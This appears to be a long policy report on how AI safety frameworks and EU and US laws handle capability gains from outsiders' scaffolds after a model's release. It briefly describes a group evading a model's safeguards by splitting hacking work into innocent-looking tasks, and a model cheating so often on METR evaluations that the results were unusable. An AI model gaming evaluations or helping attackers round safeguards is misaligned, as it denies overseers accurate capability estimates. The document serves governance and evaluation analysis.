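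The new rules required a comprehensive assessment if a model showed a fourfold rise in effective compute on automated tests, or if six months' worth of elicitation methods had accumulated. Otherwise the model needed no further testing unless the executive responsible for the policy asked for it.

It was less clear how this applied to a model already in use. Anthropic promised to test "routinely" and to carry out preliminary checks on new and existing models "as needed". Each check compared a model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. Suppose Anthropic comprehensively assessed model A in January and its successor, model B, in May. By July, there would be six months of new scaffolds since model A's assessment, but only two months' worth since model B's. The text leaves open whether model A would then be due for a retest.

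Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule with a requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Enhancements counted as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use them without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. The requirement was meant to account for customers who fine-tuned a model through Anthropic's own service and thieves who improved a stolen copy. Anthropic's testers also had to forecast informally how much elicitation would improve before the next assessment.

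This shifted the burden of proof to Anthropic. If it couldn't show that a model was far enough from a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so uncertainty about future scaffolds favoured stronger safeguards. But outsiders could no longer check a specific number, such as whether Anthropic's tests really triggered six times below the danger level, and they couldn't easily tell how large an advance Anthropic would find surprising.

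What counts as "widely accessible" can also change quickly. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework for the 2025 espionage campaign, but ten months later anyone could download similar software. Custom scaffolds that a developer leaves out of its tests may become common well before it retires the model.

The campaign also involved hacking, for which Anthropic had set no formal threshold and therefore no safety margin. Version 2.0 listed hacking only as a subject for ongoing assessment, with tests either before or after release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept that arrangement along with the fourfold and six-month triggers, and the July 2026 version has no threshold for hacking either. Yet some of the largest measured gains from better scaffolds and larger token budgets have been in hacking.

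### When distance from the threshold stops being a defence

When Anthropic published version 2.0, it also reviewed how well it had followed the first version. It had finished its latest tests three days late. In one field, its staff had not explicitly designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because they had no technique that could predict a buffer with confidence. They had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the tester uses the best.

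Anthropic judged that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and that none of these lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe. The three-day delay was trivial and, according to the company, gave its staff time to improve their elicitation, but the missing techniques mattered more. Davidson and colleagues' estimates for chain of thought alone ranged from a factor of 1.2 to more than 9. For a model just below the trigger, a factor of 2 would have exceeded the 1.5 left over between tests, and a factor of 9 would have exceeded the whole buffer.

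The buffer alone therefore couldn't justify Anthropic's confidence. A better justification would be that its models were still far below even the trigger. If a model needs 50 times more effective compute to become dangerous, a tester whose estimate is off by a factor of 9 will still reach the right conclusion. This argument was reasonable in October 2024, when Anthropic held all its models to the ASL-2 standard, but a model that needs only 1.25 times more effective compute leaves almost no room for error.

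By 2026 Anthropic could no longer make this argument about biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more capable models are available before they finish.

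Much the same happened with AI research. Anthropic had set a threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. When it is this uncertain whether a model is below the threshold, even a modest improvement in the scaffold could push the model over it.

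Anthropic responded to this uncertainty about biology by activating its ASL-3 safeguards early for the relevant models, in May 2025. It says it has taken the same precautionary approach whenever it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. This provides a safety margin because if a better scaffold later pushes a model past the threshold, the required safeguards are already running. A better scaffold can still help someone get around the safeguards, as GTG-1002 did by splitting its attacks into innocent-looking tasks, or bring the model closer to the next threshold.

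The next threshold is harder to prepare for, since starting early is of limited use if the developer has no adequate precautions to take. Anthropic warns that the safeguards it had envisaged for more capable models may be impossible for a single company to put in place. Security against the most capable state attackers, for example, would probably need government help.

### Risk Reports since February 2026

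Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must cover all its publicly available models and certain internal ones, present test results, describe safeguards and assess the remaining risk.

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed. A better scaffold for a model already on sale does not trigger either requirement, however much it improves the model.

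Anthropic would not have to cover such a scaffold until its next regular report. Each report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. If a scaffold appeared just after that date and Anthropic published the next report six months after the current one, nearly seven months could pass before Anthropic had to cover it in a report.

Even then, the report might not contain new tests of the old model. Anthropic has to present evaluations and other evidence for each model, but the policy doesn't explicitly require it to repeat those evaluations with the latest scaffolds. It can also analyse similar models together. But the new system has one clear advantage over version 2.0, because it puts every model in public use back under review at least twice a year.

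| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (2024–25) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Sixfold in effective compute | "Sufficiently below" the threshold, with no number | No general margin |
| Regular interval | Three months | Six months of accumulated enhancements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Trigger based on capability | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Fourfold rise in effective compute | Release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
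| Allowance for later enhancements | Techniques costing under 1% of training | Widely accessible techniques, short of surprising advances | No specific rule |

A worrying test result also has less definite consequences than before. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework committed it to pausing or restricting a model if the required safeguards were missing. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it fears that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace. It commits to delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, though it remains free to pause in others.

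Anthropic promises to describe the absolute risk of its models, even where competitors' models add as much risk or more. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of Anthropic's governing bodies, can also request a review.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and METR

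Google DeepMind started with similar numbers. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also promised early-warning tests with a safety buffer large enough to cover the time between rounds of testing.

In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced the figures with an "alert threshold", a test score that warns that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The company can lower this threshold or test more often if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. It also tries to give models suitable scaffolds during testing. An adjustable threshold lets the margin follow the actual rate of progress, but readers of the framework can't tell how large the margin is at any given time.

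OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 version sets no compute threshold. It applies to new frontier models and to updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the changes mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.

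These last triggers are useful because they depend on how OpenAI offers the model, which determines what outsiders can change. OpenAI knows when it will open a fine-tuning service, so it can test the model first. But it doesn't control when someone outside the company invents a better scaffold, and a new scaffold wouldn't set off these triggers because it doesn't change how OpenAI offers the model.

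In its 2024 guidance on testing, METR also recommends a safety margin, but the 8-point gain in its experiment with better agents was too uncertain to determine how large the margin should be.

### How twelve frameworks allow for enhancements

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave 0% if a framework didn't mention a practice, 50% if it covered the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

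Four of the criteria bear directly on whether an assessment remains valid as outsiders improve a model:

| What the framework should describe | Highest scores | The rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| How often the company tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less |
| Elicitation that matches what attackers could do | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five scored 0% |
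| How post-training enhancements affect the assessment | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | All lower |
| Changes in outside risk, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten scored 10% or less |

Anthropic received full marks for testing frequency because it was the only company with both a fixed interval and a trigger based on compute. Naver, a South Korean technology company, had committed to testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. No company scored above 50% for post-training enhancements.

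Overall scores were low, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. They consider low scores natural in such a young field, but argue that vague commitments make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or check whether it did what it promised.

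The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less in practice. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model card its framework had led readers to expect. The scores also don't measure the quality of a test. A company could earn 100% for frequency by testing every three months with a poor scaffold, and Anthropic's 2024 review shows that a company with a strict schedule can still leave out basic elicitation techniques. The boundaries between scores are partly a matter of judgement, although at least two other researchers checked each one. SaferAI had also helped to write one of the frameworks, for the Emirati company G42.

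Anthropic's results are also for a policy that is no longer in force. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2, which included the fourfold trigger and the allowance for widely accessible enhancements. Anthropic removed both in version 3.0, two months after the comparison appeared.

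## Testing and retesting duties in European and American law

Anthropic could drop its fourfold retest trigger because it had written the rule itself. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep assessing their most advanced models for as long as they offer them in the EU. California's law on advanced models, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish what they do. Both laws place these duties on the company that develops a model, so someone who builds a better scaffold around the model generally has no duty to test it for dangerous capabilities.

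### The AI Act and its voluntary code

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control among its examples. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The model's provider, usually the company that developed it, must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights.

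These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission can demand information, test a model itself and require a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

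In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the Act as requiring providers to assess risks continuously, from the start of a model's main training run until the end of its use. On this reading, one assessment before release isn't enough. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they don't bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how a provider can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. For companies that sign, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Other companies must show by other means that they comply with the duties, and they may face more requests for information and access to their models. Unlike following an official EU standard, following the Code doesn't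 create a legal presumption of compliance.

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, has so far worked mainly through technical discussions with companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expected to intensify these discussions after August 2026 and to use its formal powers when they were not enough. Much of the enforcement may therefore happen out of public view.

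### Elicitation and safety margins in the Code

The Code's rules on dangerous capabilities are in its Safety and Security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter covers models and not the products built on them, but its signatories recognise that a risk assessment should include the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. In terms of f(w, s, b), a provider has to consider the scaffolds and token budgets that users are likely to choose, as well as its own.

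Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the scaffold, the tools and the computing power per task, and by fine-tuning the model. They have to meet two minimum standards:

- They must match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in each risk scenario. For state espionage, this could mean building a framework like GTG-1002's.
- They must match the expected use of the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. This covers products they are planning or considering. It also covers products that already use similar models, if they know of them and can't rule out a similar use.

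A provider whose customers run its previous model in elaborate agents therefore can't rely on testing the new one with a bare prompt. Its testers should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

The chapter defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so the required standard rises as methods improve, and a scaffold that was good enough in January may not be in December. However, the chapter sets no minimum token budget and names no scaffolds, so companies can interpret the standard differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported practices of eight companies with this part of the Code. These include flexible token limits in hacking tests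 and five attempts per task in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Signatories to the Code normally divide each risk into measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, the Code also requires them to leave a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment, abilities the testers failed to elicit, and ways around the safeguards.

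The Code gives no figure for this margin. One simple way to set it for a capability test would be

m = u + g,

where u is the number of points the testers may have missed and g is the number that outsiders may add before the next assessment. Suppose a tier begins at a 50% success rate, u is 5 points and g is 12. The margin is then 17 points, and precautions start at 33%. Another company could estimate g at 3 points for the same model and start at 42%.

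Each company must send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its margin and lists the foreseeable conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. The public gets a summary at most. A regulator can therefore question an estimate of 3 points, but outside researchers may never see it.

### Duties after release

After release, four parts of the Code can lead to another assessment:

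| Part of the Code | What sets it off | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter evaluations | Trigger points the company chooses, such as elapsed time, more training or a larger budget per task | Run quick tests, which it can automate |
| Monitoring | Runs continuously until the company stops offering the model | Gather information about the model's capabilities and use |
| Update after a change | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the safety justification | Reassess the risks and update the Model Report within a reasonable time |
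| Regular update | Six months, if the model is among the company's most capable | Reassess the risks and send the AI Office an updated report |

The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the Code's elicitation standard. They are quick enough to run often, but a test with an old scaffold could easily miss what a new scaffold can do. A company therefore also needs to watch what outsiders are building. The Code's suggested monitoring methods include public leaderboards, software repositories, online forums and rewards for people who report flaws. By watching ARC Prize's leaderboard, Google would have learned within weeks of releasing Gemini 3 Pro that Poetiq had improved the model's score by 23 points.

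Signatories must also give suitable independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This lets the evaluators look for better scaffolds without first having to get past the model's safeguards. The monitoring duty ends when the company stops offering the model, which leaves a gap for open-weight models because other people may go on using their copies for years.

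The duty to update after a change comes closest to requiring a retest when outsiders build scaffolds for a model. The Code's examples of relevant changes include access to additional tools, more computing power per task, new ways of building the model into products, and developments that cast doubt on earlier tests. The duty can apply even if the company didn't cause the change. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. For other changes, the terms "materially" and "a reasonable amount of time" leave room for dispute.

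A company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed, or if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month. The Code's examples of changed capabilities include extra tools and more computing power, so a company would struggle to argue that a model has the same capabilities just because it has the same weights.

Older models also drop out of the regular schedule once they are no longer among the company's most capable. The company must still issue an update for them after a change, but only if it notices the change. Anthropic's policy is stricter here, since its Risk Reports cover every publicly available model at least twice a year. But the Code requires a full risk assessment for each update, though a company can reuse the parts that are still appropriate.

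A further exemption covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model the company has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must not create materially different risks. If a new scaffold later makes the reference model dangerous, the new model can lose its exemption. The company then has six months to find another reference model or apply the full rules to the new one.

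Serious incidents can also lead to a new assessment. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cyberattack, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of that involvement. An attack like GTG-1002's could meet this condition and would also be evidence that the company's tests or safeguards had missed something.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

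A company that changes another company's model could become a provider itself, with its own duty to assess the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses the training compute of the modification:

C_modification > C_original / 3.

For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is one third of that, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the second company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original training took, it uses one third of the Act's threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms the one-third test and says that companies become providers this way only in exceptional circumstances.

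Most fine-tuning falls far below this threshold, as the costs in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues show. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold, but expects it to matter more as companies spend more on modifying models. It argues that the threshold should be high because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change. This suggests that the original provider should try to foresee the effects of smaller ones.

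The compute used to modify a model can be a poor guide to how much the modification raises risk. For example, someone could publish a version of gpt-oss without its refusals and increase the risk considerably while using far less than a third of the original training compute.

A scaffold that involves no training falls outside the test. The guidelines don't mention scaffolds by name, but they define training compute as the computation used to train the model. An agent can use billions of tokens for a customer without changing any weights, so C_modification stays at zero. If the firm later trained the model on its agent's output, that training would count. The compute used to generate the output would also count, unless the output was public.

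The Commission is unlikely to treat a scaffold builder as the provider of the model, because under the guidelines a company that builds someone else's model into a product may be the provider of an "AI system", a separate role with different duties. A court might take a different view, since the one-third test is only indicative and a scaffold can change what a model can do.

With hosted fine-tuning, it is less clear whether the customer or the developer modified the model. The customer chooses the training data, but the developer usually controls the weights, and the Commission considers that control an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the new version remains part of the original model, which the developer must continue to assess.

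### A stronger agent on another company's model

Suppose company A has signed the Code and offers a model with systemic risk through an interface. In January, the model succeeds on 28% of a set of hacking tasks. The next risk tier begins at 50%, but A keeps a 15-point margin, so precautions start at 35%. In April, firm B launches a security-testing agent in Europe that uses A's model without retraining it. The model succeeds on 45% of the same tasks when it runs in this agent.

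B doesn't become a provider of the model and doesn't have to repeat A's dangerous-capability tests, but it does have to follow the rules for AI systems. Luca Bertuzzi reports in *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (2026) that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Act covers agents mainly as general-purpose AI systems. The AI Office was still assessing the new risks that agents pose.

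The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to certain high-risk uses, such as hiring, and may not cover a general security tool. The EU has also postponed these duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the package aims to simplify the Act and applies from 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for the high-risk duties are December 2027 and August 2028.

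Once A learns what B's agent can do, it must reassess the hacking risk within a reasonable time, because the 17-point gain is larger than the margin and the new score is above the level at which A planned to take precautions. It can reuse its work on biology if B's scaffold doesn't affect the biological risk. If A finds that the hacking risk is no longer acceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. It has to give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, although the Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if A sends an interim report.

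Small changes to the example can affect who has to act and when:

| Change to the example | Who has to reassess the model | When |
|---|---|---|
| B keeps the agent's abilities secret | A | At the six-month update in July, when A may still not know about the gain |
| A no longer counts the model among its most capable | A, if it learns of the gain | Within a reasonable time, but with no six-month update |
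| A puts a similar scaffold into its own product, materially changing what the model can do | A | Before offering the new version |
| A has not signed the Code | A, under the Act's continuous duty | No fixed interval |
| A has published the weights | A, but it can't recall existing copies | Within a reasonable time of learning of the gain |
| B retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute | B, for its modified version | B must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on a provider's duties |

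The outcome in most of these cases depends on whether A finds out about B's agent. B may have good commercial reasons not to explain how its agent works, and a criminal group would not report its scaffold. The AI Office could look for such developments itself, but the experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter doubted that it had enough staff. They complained that nobody there had the job of following the latest developments in AI, and recommended a technical foresight unit. The Office has since taken a step in this direction with a call for bids for technical help on AI safety, which, according to the European Commission, includes a contract for evaluating AI agents.

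### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train would therefore exceed the threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, but adding a scaffold would not change the total.

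Deployment is the main trigger for duties under California's law. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", according to the legal text quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report covers the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risks include the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

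Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing these risks and, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, update it at least once a year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the framework must also cover the criteria that trigger updates and required disclosures. Large developers therefore have considerable freedom to decide how much a model must change before they publish a new report. The yearly deadline applies to the framework, so a developer could meet it without retesting any of its older models.

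If firm B built its agent in California, the law's deployment trigger probably wouldn't apply, because B hasn't trained a frontier model and A hasn't deployed a modified one. The answer would be less certain if A put a much better scaffold into its own product without changing the weights. It would then depend on whether a "version" of a model means only its weights or also the software that A supplies with them.

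SB 53 doesn't require annual outside audits, although ZwillGen notes that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, included them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An annual audit is due even if the developer has changed nothing, so it could in principle reveal what an outsider's scaffold has added, but only if the auditor tests the model again with current scaffolds. An audit that only checked whether the developer had followed its own framework would miss the gain, and even a thorough audit could come many months after the scaffold appeared.

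Government testers can examine some models without waiting for a developer to act. For example, CAISI, the federal testing body, could retest the open-weight GLM-5.2 whenever a better scaffold appeared.

Companies that sell the same model in Europe and California have to follow both sets of rules. If company A reassesses its model because of company B's agent, the results also apply to A's Californian customers, since they use the same weights. But A would send its full report to the AI Office in confidence, and SB 53 probably wouldn't require A to publish a new report.

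## Proposals for keeping an assessment valid after release

An outsider's scaffold can make a model's last assessment out of date, and often nobody has a clear duty to repeat the assessment. In January 2025, after testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of OpenAI's o1, METR reported that it had found no significant evidence of dangerous capabilities in either model but couldn't put a robust upper limit on what they could do. It concluded that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk. In earlier tests of o1-preview, a few days of work had made the agent substantially better.

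Two weeks before, METR had argued more broadly that testing before sale suits cars, toys and medicines because those products mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can do harm before it has any customers, if someone steals the weights, an employee misuses the model, or an agent working inside the company pursues goals nobody intended. METR called testing before release probably necessary but "insufficient to ensure safety on its own". It wanted companies to test before widespread internal use, forecast capabilities before training, protect the weights better and tell the public more.

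Those recommendations mostly apply before release. Several other proposals account for what outsiders may do afterwards, either by making the first assessment more demanding or by limiting how long anyone relies on it.

### Giving testers an advantage over users

Testers usually have weeks to find out what a model can do, while its users have years. Developers can partly make up for this by giving testers advantages that users won't get, such as a version not trained to refuse requests, permission to fine-tune the model, or access to its full reasoning. If testers with these advantages still can't make the model do a dangerous task, users without them will probably fail too.

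The testers' advantage over outsiders works like a measured safety margin. Suppose the testers reach a 35% success rate with a version of the model that never refuses, while the best outsider could reach 25% with the released version, a margin of 10 points. If better scaffolds add 12 points over the next year, outsiders could reach 37%, and the developer can no longer rely on the test result.

Privileged access doesn't guarantee a usable result. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of the model, its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. But the model cheated so often that METR did not consider any of its time-horizon estimates robust. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate's confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

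Fine-tuning also has limits as a way to reveal hidden abilities. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers need examples to train the model on, and have none for kinds of attack that nobody has discovered. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model might do better by using inhuman strategies than by imitating people, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

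Testers lose most of their advantage over outsiders if the developer publishes the weights. Outsiders can then remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it themselves, so testers stay ahead only if they have more skill, better data or more computing power.

### What frozen weights do and don't guarantee

A developer could also identify what makes an assessment out of date and retest when that happens. A change to the weights is an obvious trigger, but Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin argue in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (September 2026) that retesting only then isn't enough. The three, who work at the software company OnCorps, examine when coding agents that repeatedly revise their own work stop improving, and whether unchanged weights show that they have stopped.

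The proof is short. Let V(z) be the quality of a draft z on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that round t of revision raises the expected quality by at least η_t. After T rounds, the expected quality is at least

V(z₀) + η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T,

where z₀ is the first draft. Quality can't exceed 1, so the gains can't add up to more than 1 − V(z₀). If the first draft scores 0.6, the agent can gain 0.05 per round for at most eight rounds. If it keeps revising forever, its gains have to shrink towards zero.

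The same argument works for any lower ceiling B, with B in place of 1. Gains could stay above a fixed minimum forever only if quality had no ceiling. That can't happen on a test scored out of 100%, though it might on an open-ended measure such as transactions per second.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe this result as elementary, and they verified the algebra with Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs. To apply it to a model with frozen weights, they need two assumptions that Lean can't check:

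- Rewriting the scaffold can let an agent reach solutions that it couldn't reach before, even though the weights stay the same.
- The weights W impose an ultimate ceiling, V\*(W), on what the agent can achieve with any scaffold the model can construct.

If both are true, an agent with frozen weights will eventually level off, but it may improve a great deal first. In the paper's example, an agent is working on a software test that passes or fails unpredictably. The agent could write a small program that isolates the cause, keep it, and use it in later rounds to check repairs it previously couldn't check.

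A ceiling on a model's score keeps the model safe only if the ceiling is below the danger threshold. Suppose a model scores 30% in its test and the threshold is 50%. If the ceiling is 45%, no scaffold covered by the assumption can make the model dangerous by this measure, but if the ceiling is 90%, one might. The tester can't tell from the 30% score which ceiling the model has.

The second assumption also leaves out much of what outsiders do, because it covers only scaffolds the model itself could build. Human programmers may build better ones, and they can add other models, as Land did when he combined three on the ARC puzzles. The limits of one model's weights no longer apply to the whole system in that case. A scaffold that retrains the model can also raise the limit on what the model can do.

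Naptime's gains with GPT-4 Turbo make the first assumption plausible. But a higher success rate may mean only that the agent finds the same solutions more reliably, not that it finds new ones.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the two, but they have not run it. The researchers would keep one model and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. The agent has no tools.
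2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

The agent would attempt the same tasks in each scaffold and complete every round, even after solving a task. The researchers would measure the gain per round and the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts. If that share rose with a richer scaffold at the same k, the agent would be solving tasks it had failed in every attempt with the simpler one, which would support the first assumption. If the share stayed flat, the richer scaffolds would not be increasing the number of tasks the agent can solve, and an auditor who monitored only the weights would not miss any new capability from these scaffolds.

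The available data show agents' gains levelling off, but don't establish why. In one experiment, two Claude models had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. Over three successive measurements, the average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.029 for Claude Sonnet and from 0.097 to 0.033 for the weaker Claude Haiku. Part of the decline may have occurred because agents stopped once they solved a task, leaving harder tasks for later rounds. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, code changes also tended to get smaller as a session went on. The same was true of 9,395 sessions by people working before AI tools existed, so a limit on what the model can achieve isn't needed to explain the pattern.

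### How company frameworks schedule reassessment

In an appendix, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compare their argument with the safety frameworks of three companies. They acknowledge that these companies already test with good scaffolds, but criticize them for deciding when to retest mostly by looking at training. Google DeepMind, for example, reassesses a model when it completes a post-training run. An outsider who builds a better scaffold doesn't trigger a reassessment, so the safety margin has to cover the resulting gain.

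OpenAI's framework could require a new assessment for some new scaffolds, even if the model inside them is old. It describes a one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use, and it covers any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including important agents that OpenAI uses only internally. But OpenAI judges what counts as substantial, and the rule seems to be aimed at its own agents, not its customers'.

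The appendix is wrong about Anthropic's current rules. It cites version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy for the fourfold compute trigger and the six-month allowance for enhancements, but those rules were in versions 2.0 to 2.2. Anthropic must now publish its Risk Reports at regular intervals whether or not it has trained anything, so the criticism applies only to the time between reports.

### Comparing the remedies

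Each way of dealing with later improvements depends on different information and fails in different circumstances.

| Remedy | What it requires | Where it fails | With open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger safety margin | An estimate of later gains | A new scaffold adds more than expected, or the margin holds back harmless models | Possible, but it must cover all later gains |
| Expiry date | A rule for what happens when the assessment expires | A dangerous scaffold appears before the date | The assessment can expire, but people can keep using the model |
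| Retest at fixed intervals | Testers, computing power and current scaffolds | Gains between tests go unnoticed | Possible, but the developer can't recall copies |
| Retest after a new scaffold | Someone to watch for scaffolds and decide which ones matter | The builder keeps the scaffold secret, or an agent builds it during a run | Possible, but the developer can't recall copies |
| Monitoring with power to withdraw access | Records of use and staff to investigate them | Attackers disguise their requests or do damage before detection | Unavailable |
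| Forecast of scaffold gains | Past measurements on similar tasks | Progress suddenly speeds up | Possible, but it must cover the model's whole useful life |

METR (2024) recommends a safety margin for improvements the developer makes before the next round of tests, and for those that reckless or malicious outsiders make, particularly with stolen weights. The margin for the developer's improvements only has to last until the next test, but the margin for outsiders' improvements has no such end date.

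Barnett and Thiergart raise another problem. A margin relies on a model being able to do easier warning tasks before it can do the dangerous task. A better elicitation method could improve performance on both at once, leaving the developer no time to react.

**Expiry dates and forecasts.** A developer can also use a forecast to state how long an assessment should remain valid. METR did something similar in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and considered what further development could lead to over the next six months.

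METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. It then bootstrapped its data to get many plausible combinations of that horizon and the rate at which OpenAI's models were improving. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had similar models internally for some time before the release. It took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even this was too low for either of the two dangers it was considering: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that can survive and acquire resources without human help.

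METR's forecast assumed no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR had not independently verified, including that the company had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically.

In June 2026, METR's standard method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, below the forecast's worst case for two months earlier. This only weakly supports the forecast, because the confidence interval ran from 5 to 40 hours and METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

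METR was also forecasting OpenAI's next models, not what outsiders might do with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It tried that model in Codex and one other scaffold, neither of which seemed to help, but it couldn't test scaffolds that somebody might invent in the following six months. To forecast their effect, researchers would need to know how much successive scaffolds had improved the same model on the same tasks. Lifland and colleagues found too little data for such forecasts in 2024. The experiment that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed would provide some of that data.

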